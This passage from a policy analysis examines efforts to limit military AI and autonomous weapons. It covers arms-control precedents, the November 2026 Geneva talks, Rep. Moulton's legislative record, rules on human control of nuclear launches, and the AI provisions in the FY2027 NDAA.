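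His other precedent is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. He pointed out that these weapons are fairly easy to make, yet neither friendly nor hostile armies use them. The ban has no inspectors, so it is a counterexample to the claim that arms control is worthless without them. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, whereas Moulton has called AI "the future of warfare". Trabucco, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, warns in her essay that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Violations of the laser ban would also be easier to notice, because a group of soldiers with burned retinas is evidence of a crime, while the wreckage of a drone strike may look the same whether or not a person approved it.

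Trabucco's examples are expanding bullets and chemical weapons. Countries banned expanding bullets, which cause terrible wounds, in 1899, but many colonial powers argued that the ban applied only to wars among European nations. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but not stockpiling. They agreed to ban production and possession, with inspections, only in 1993. Trabucco concludes that a written rule is not enough without verification and a strong taboo. Inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, but algorithms "leave few physical traces".

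An example Moulton gave GBH shows how serious this problem is. He imagined Vladimir Putin receiving a killer robot that would limit civilian casualties, but would kill everything in its path if somebody turned off a switch. Moulton meant this as a reason to have rules. But an inspector could approve the robot with the switch on, and a soldier could turn the switch off after the inspector left. Engineers could do the same to a thousand robots at once with a software update.

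Conn offers a partial solution. She compares autonomous weapons to aircraft, where crash investigators study the logs to find out whether the pilot or the technology failed and who was responsible. She wants people to answer for decisions throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to training, not just when it attacks. A treaty could require countries to keep such records, which would be easier to check than the code. But records detailed enough to prove compliance might also show a rival how to defeat the weapon. Moulton's precedents therefore support narrow limits on things armies can do without, such as AI control of nuclear launches, more than they support a broad treaty on military AI.

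### A ban, voluntary norms or existing law

Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty and helped found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organizations. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, along with any that target people, and would require meaningful human control over all others. This goes further than Moulton in one respect, because a weapon that targets people would be illegal even under supervision. Unlike the treaty the task force proposed, this one would not cover civilian AI. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favor of negotiating a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. That is about four times as many as the Congressional Research Service lists as calling for a ban, probably because many governments would accept such a treaty but not a complete ban.

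The organization's case applies whatever China does. It argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot understand the subtle signs of a person's intentions, and that biases in their algorithms could put some groups at greater risk. It would also be difficult to hold an operator or developer accountable for a system nobody can fully predict. Better AI could weaken the first objection, and US officials have long argued that it would make attacks more precise. Accountability is harder to solve because even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person.

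The Biden administration preferred voluntary norms. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It contained twelve sets of best practices, including rigorous testing and steps to reduce unintended bias, and called for accountability through "a responsible human chain of command and control". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal note, explains that the nonbinding form gives militaries flexibility and implies that existing law is adequate. Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, called the approach "responsible speed". An official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine a treaty.

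Governments can adopt voluntary norms quickly and drop them just as quickly. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service, reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2023. China even joined a separate and looser call to action at the Hague summit. But RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, found that only 40 states had endorsed the document from the third such summit, held in Spain in February 2026, compared with more than 60 at the second and more than 50 at the first. The United States and China both declined to endorse it even though it was nonbinding, which is bad news for Moulton's hopes of a treaty.

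Opponents of new binding limits argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm, however a weapon chooses its targets. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Washington wanted something more like guidelines than a treaty for this reason, and that Russia, India and Turkey supported its position. The argument is sound but incomplete. Existing law covers most of Moulton's second principle but not his first, because it has no explicit rule that a person must approve each attack.

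The US position has also hardened. In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles that spelled out what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got safeguards removed from a nonbinding UN text, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Washington Post. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a fuller summary in Ukrainian, adds that requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably were also removed, in about 15 hours of closed talks. Each of the two countries brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted review requirement was a version of the human control that Moulton had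 wanted the United States to lead the world toward.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, says that the members have passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years.

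Countries met for a week in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned beforehand that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year, and a clear majority backed negotiations on one by 2028. The United States preferred guidelines and had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft text discussed in September, according to Le Poidevin.

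*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. He writes that the majority kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. A binding "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and nonbinding elements. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

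The final decision gives countries until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and leaves open whether it will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. The step is smaller than it sounds because the UN expert group on these weapons already had a mandate in 2023 to work out possible measures by consensus, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules, and neither has shown any sign of wanting them.

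Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere, as other governments did when they negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the consensus rule. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still stigmatize the weapons, and Human Rights Watch could reasonably count that as progress. But the treaty would do little for Moulton's strategic argument, because the countries whose weapons worry him most would probably stay out.

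## Amendments, votes and the fate of the recommendations

As a House member, Moulton had no vote on treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. But he voted on the NDAA every year and sat on the committee that drafts it, so he could have tried to write his two principles for AI weapons into American law. He does not appear to have done so. His clearest legislative act on military AI was backing another member's amendment in 2023 to keep nuclear launches under human control.

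### What Moulton proposed instead

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838* (2025) lists amendments from the July 2025 markup, including at least eight by Moulton that passed by voice vote. None of these eight concerns AI. Moulton asked for briefings on upgrades to the F-35 fighter and on commercial satellite sensing, and for a strategy to strengthen deterrence in the Indo-Pacific with allies. He also got the committee to bar spending on missile interceptors that a company would provide by subscription.

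He lost five recorded votes at the same session, two of them by 28–29, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 Markup Amendment Tracker*. One of the five amendments would have stopped the defense secretary from pausing lethal aid to Ukraine without the president's approval. Another, the House Armed Services Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 3838 Offered by Mr. Moulton of Massachusetts* (2025), would have made it national policy "to rely on nuclear deterrence" against large missile attacks by powerful rivals. Both fit his role as the senior Democrat on strategic forces, and both failed 27–30.

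In June 2026 he lost four more recorded votes, by margins of two to six. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Committee Markup Amendment Tracker* gives the tallies but not the subjects. One of his proposals that day was to cut defense spending, and it was apparently the $150 billion cut that Defense Daily reported, about 13% of the total. "I just don't trust the administration to use this historical budget appropriately," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate*.

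AI amendments were not especially hard to pass. At the 2025 markup, the House Armed Services Committee agreed by voice vote to a proposal by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, for a survey of how AI models tend to behave in national security decisions. It also agreed to a proposal by John Garamendi, another California Democrat, for a report on how AI might escalate a nuclear crisis, a subject within the remit of Moulton's own subcommittee.

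The full House considered no amendments by Moulton when it debated the fiscal 2027 bill in July 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The House accepted an amendment by André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of its twice-yearly reports on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The public would then see some of the information that now goes only to lawmakers.

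The evidence is thinner for the fiscal 2021 to 2025 bills. Committee members pass many minor amendments in bundles, so Moulton or Banks may have won a small AI provision in those years. A major one would probably have attracted attention. Being in the minority since 2023 has made it harder for Moulton to win contested votes, but it did not stop other Democrats from passing modest AI measures. His preference for letting the military services move faster on their own may explain why he did not legislate on AI adoption, but not why he proposed limits on AI weapons only in speeches and interviews.

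### Human control of nuclear launches

In 2023, Moulton backed an amendment by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would have required the Pentagon to ensure that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". Kasperowicz (2023) explained in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* that people would have had the final say in selecting and engaging targets, including when, where and how to hit them. Two Republicans supported it, as did Chrissy Houlahan, who had served on the task force with Moulton.

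Military AI advisers had already told Fox News that they meant to leave final tactical decisions to humans. A law would still have been useful because a later commander or president could change that practice. But members submitted more than 1,300 proposals for the bill, and Lieu's did not become law that year. When President Biden signed the fiscal 2025 NDAA in December 2024, a campaigner for Encode, an AI advocacy group, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

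Section 1638 of the 2025 act sets a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. According to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the military may use AI in early warning and strategic communications, but people must keep the final authority to use nuclear weapons. Encode lobbied for the provision, so it had an interest in calling the policy historic. It credited Markey, Lieu and Jacobs with championing the provision in Congress and did not mention Moulton.

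If a satellite detected a possible missile launch, software could analyze the signal and warn commanders under this policy, but it could not order a response. This safeguard offers less protection if the president's only information about the attack comes from that software. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A person in his position needs some reason to doubt the machine as well as the authority to overrule it.

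The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would turn the policy into a prohibition. It would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Markey and Lieu had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would. The amendment Moulton had backed was broader than the draft because it gave people the final say over targets too.

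### Banks and Slotkin in the Senate

Two members of the task force tried to pass AI legislation after moving to the Senate. One of them, Banks, wrote the GAIN AI Act, which would make companies offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate added it to its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA in October 2025. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposed the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final act that December. The bill reflects the task force's concern with staying ahead of China, though it would regulate chip sales rather than the Pentagon's use of the chips.

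Elissa Slotkin, now a senator from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to spy on people in the United States without a legal reason. The defense secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security.

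In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. In 2020, when Slotkin was a member, the task force made nearly the same complaint about the Pentagon's directive. Putting the standard into law would make it harder for a defense secretary to drop, but would leave it just as vague.

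Gillibrand's bill is stricter about exceptions than Slotkin's. The Pentagon could not use a fully autonomous weapon until both chambers of Congress passed a resolution approving it. Under Slotkin's bill, the secretary could issue a waiver, and opponents in Congress would have to pass a new law to stop the weapon, probably over a veto. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that he preferred a required vote when a weapon could kill civilians with almost no human involvement. Supporters of the waiver could answer that Congress may be too slow in a war. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the exceptions in both bills were very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

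Slotkin introduced her bill the same month the Pentagon cut off Anthropic over the company's terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The bill covers both subjects, so the dispute probably influenced it. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company asked for a rehearing (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

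The dispute also made the content of the law more important. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX have agreed that the Pentagon may use their AI on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". If Congress banned a particular use of autonomous weapons, those contracts would no longer permit it. As long as the law is vague, the Pentagon's lawyers largely decide what the contracts permit.

### Had the Pentagon "done almost nothing"?

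In 2023, Moulton said that the Pentagon had "done almost nothing". This was too harsh on both its use of AI and its rules for it. In February 2020, seven months before the task force reported, the Pentagon had adopted principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. In 2022, the Pentagon merged its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with other data and software offices under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who reports to the department's leaders. It had also revised its directive on autonomous weapons by the time Moulton spoke.

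Moulton had a stronger case if he meant that little of this had reached the troops. Creating an office does not in itself equip soldiers with drones, and principles without penalties are easy to ignore. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded a $200 million contract for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Jacobs got the House Armed Services Committee to ask how officials had chosen the winners.

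Six years after the task force's report, Congress is still asking for faster adoption of AI. In July 2026, the House accepted an amendment by Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, that would require a strategy for spreading AI across the Pentagon, including an account of what is holding it back. Another, by Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, urges the Air Force to have its first operational "collaborative combat aircraft" by the end of fiscal 2028, according to the House Armed Services Committee. These drones fly alongside crewed fighters and are close to what Moulton had in mind when he cited the simulated dogfights.

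The Pentagon has moved a long way toward the task force's goal of adopting AI and autonomous systems, but mostly by other means. Congress does not appear to have enacted the task force's main rule, which would require officials to evaluate an AI or autonomous alternative before funding any major program. Adoption has instead grown through larger budgets, new offices and, in 2026, a new command. It is hard to give the task force much credit, because China's military buildup and the drone war in Ukraine would have pushed the Pentagon in the same direction anyway.

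The treaty recommendation has had even less visible effect in Congress. The closest proposal was a 2023 amendment from Stephen Lynch, another Massachusetts Democrat, that would have required the Pentagon to follow the Biden administration's voluntary declaration on military AI. Kasperowicz listed it among the amendments awaiting a decision on whether they would get a vote. It would have made the declaration's norms binding on American forces without waiting for China, but it would not have bound China. The main military AI bills of 2026 also focus on what the Pentagon may do and do not seem to call for negotiations with other governments.

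A vote on cluster munitions suggests how much resistance a treaty on autonomous weapons would face. In July 2025, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, proposed a ban on funding the transfer or export of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can kill civilians years later. The House Armed Services Committee rejected the proposal 15–42, although more than 100 countries have banned the weapons altogether. Some members may have opposed it because Ukraine has received American cluster munitions. Autonomous weapons are also useful to Ukraine, so members could make the same argument against limiting them.

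### Targeting software in the House bill

The most substantial limits on military AI now before Congress are in the two versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House provision would extend the Pentagon's rules beyond autonomous weapons to AI that helps people plan attacks. It covers systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This includes software that finds targets, recommends whether to attack them, or matches them to weapons.

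The United States used AI targeting tools to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Responsible Statecraft. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though people did not necessarily have so little time to consider each target, since many would have been working at once and some of the planning must have come earlier. But a rule that a person must approve each strike does little good if that person has no time to question the software's recommendation.

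Bryan Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many specialists who can check one another's work, but that it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reaches its decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that Congress should oversee these tools, but worried that it would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved. The House text partly addresses Bender's concern by leaving the Pentagon to write the guidelines, but lawmakers would not know how strict the rules were until after they passed the bill.

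### Autonomous weapons in the Senate bill

The Senate committee's text of June 10, 2026, is more detailed. Slotkin had expected her bill to supply some of it, but senators mainly used a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. The text would write into law the directive's review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association points out that the text would also largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons, and that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

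The committee tried to make "appropriate" more specific. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. This reporting system resembles Conn's proposal to investigate autonomous weapons the way aviation authorities investigate crashes, and it would not require China's agreement.

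Under the Senate text, an operator would need some way to monitor and call off a drone that hunts tanks along the front line. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can do neither, though the drone could return to base automatically. The Pentagon might argue that a drone designed to keep attacking without a link still meets the standard because the controls work when the link does. Courts rarely rule on questions like this, so the answer would depend mostly on Pentagon lawyers and how closely Congress watched them.

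Even read strictly, the Senate committee's text would not satisfy Moulton's first principle. It requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", but a person can be responsible for launching a drone without deciding to kill the crew of a particular tank. The text would make such weapons easier to stop and investigate, but they would remain legal.

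The committee would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have more work and far fewer people to do it while spending on autonomous weapons rises steeply.

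### An unfinished bill

The war with Iran has been a bigger obstacle to the bill than AI. The House committee approved its version 44–12, and the Senate committee approved its own 18–9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). But on June 30 the House voted 198–224 against the rule for debating the bill, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). It passed the bill on July 22 by only 216–212. Most Democrats voted no because they saw the bill as support for the war, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason.

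House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements, to the bill before sending it to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass that act. Provisions on targeting software and autonomous weapons that had bipartisan support in committee were now tied to two of the year's most partisan disputes.

The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators could keep both AI provisions, since one mainly concerns software that advises people and the other weapons that can act without them. They could also drop either one, as they did with Banks's chip bill.

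Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, often in December, so the delay does not mean the bill will fail. But the bill will expire if it is unfinished when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and lawmakers would then have to start again without Moulton.
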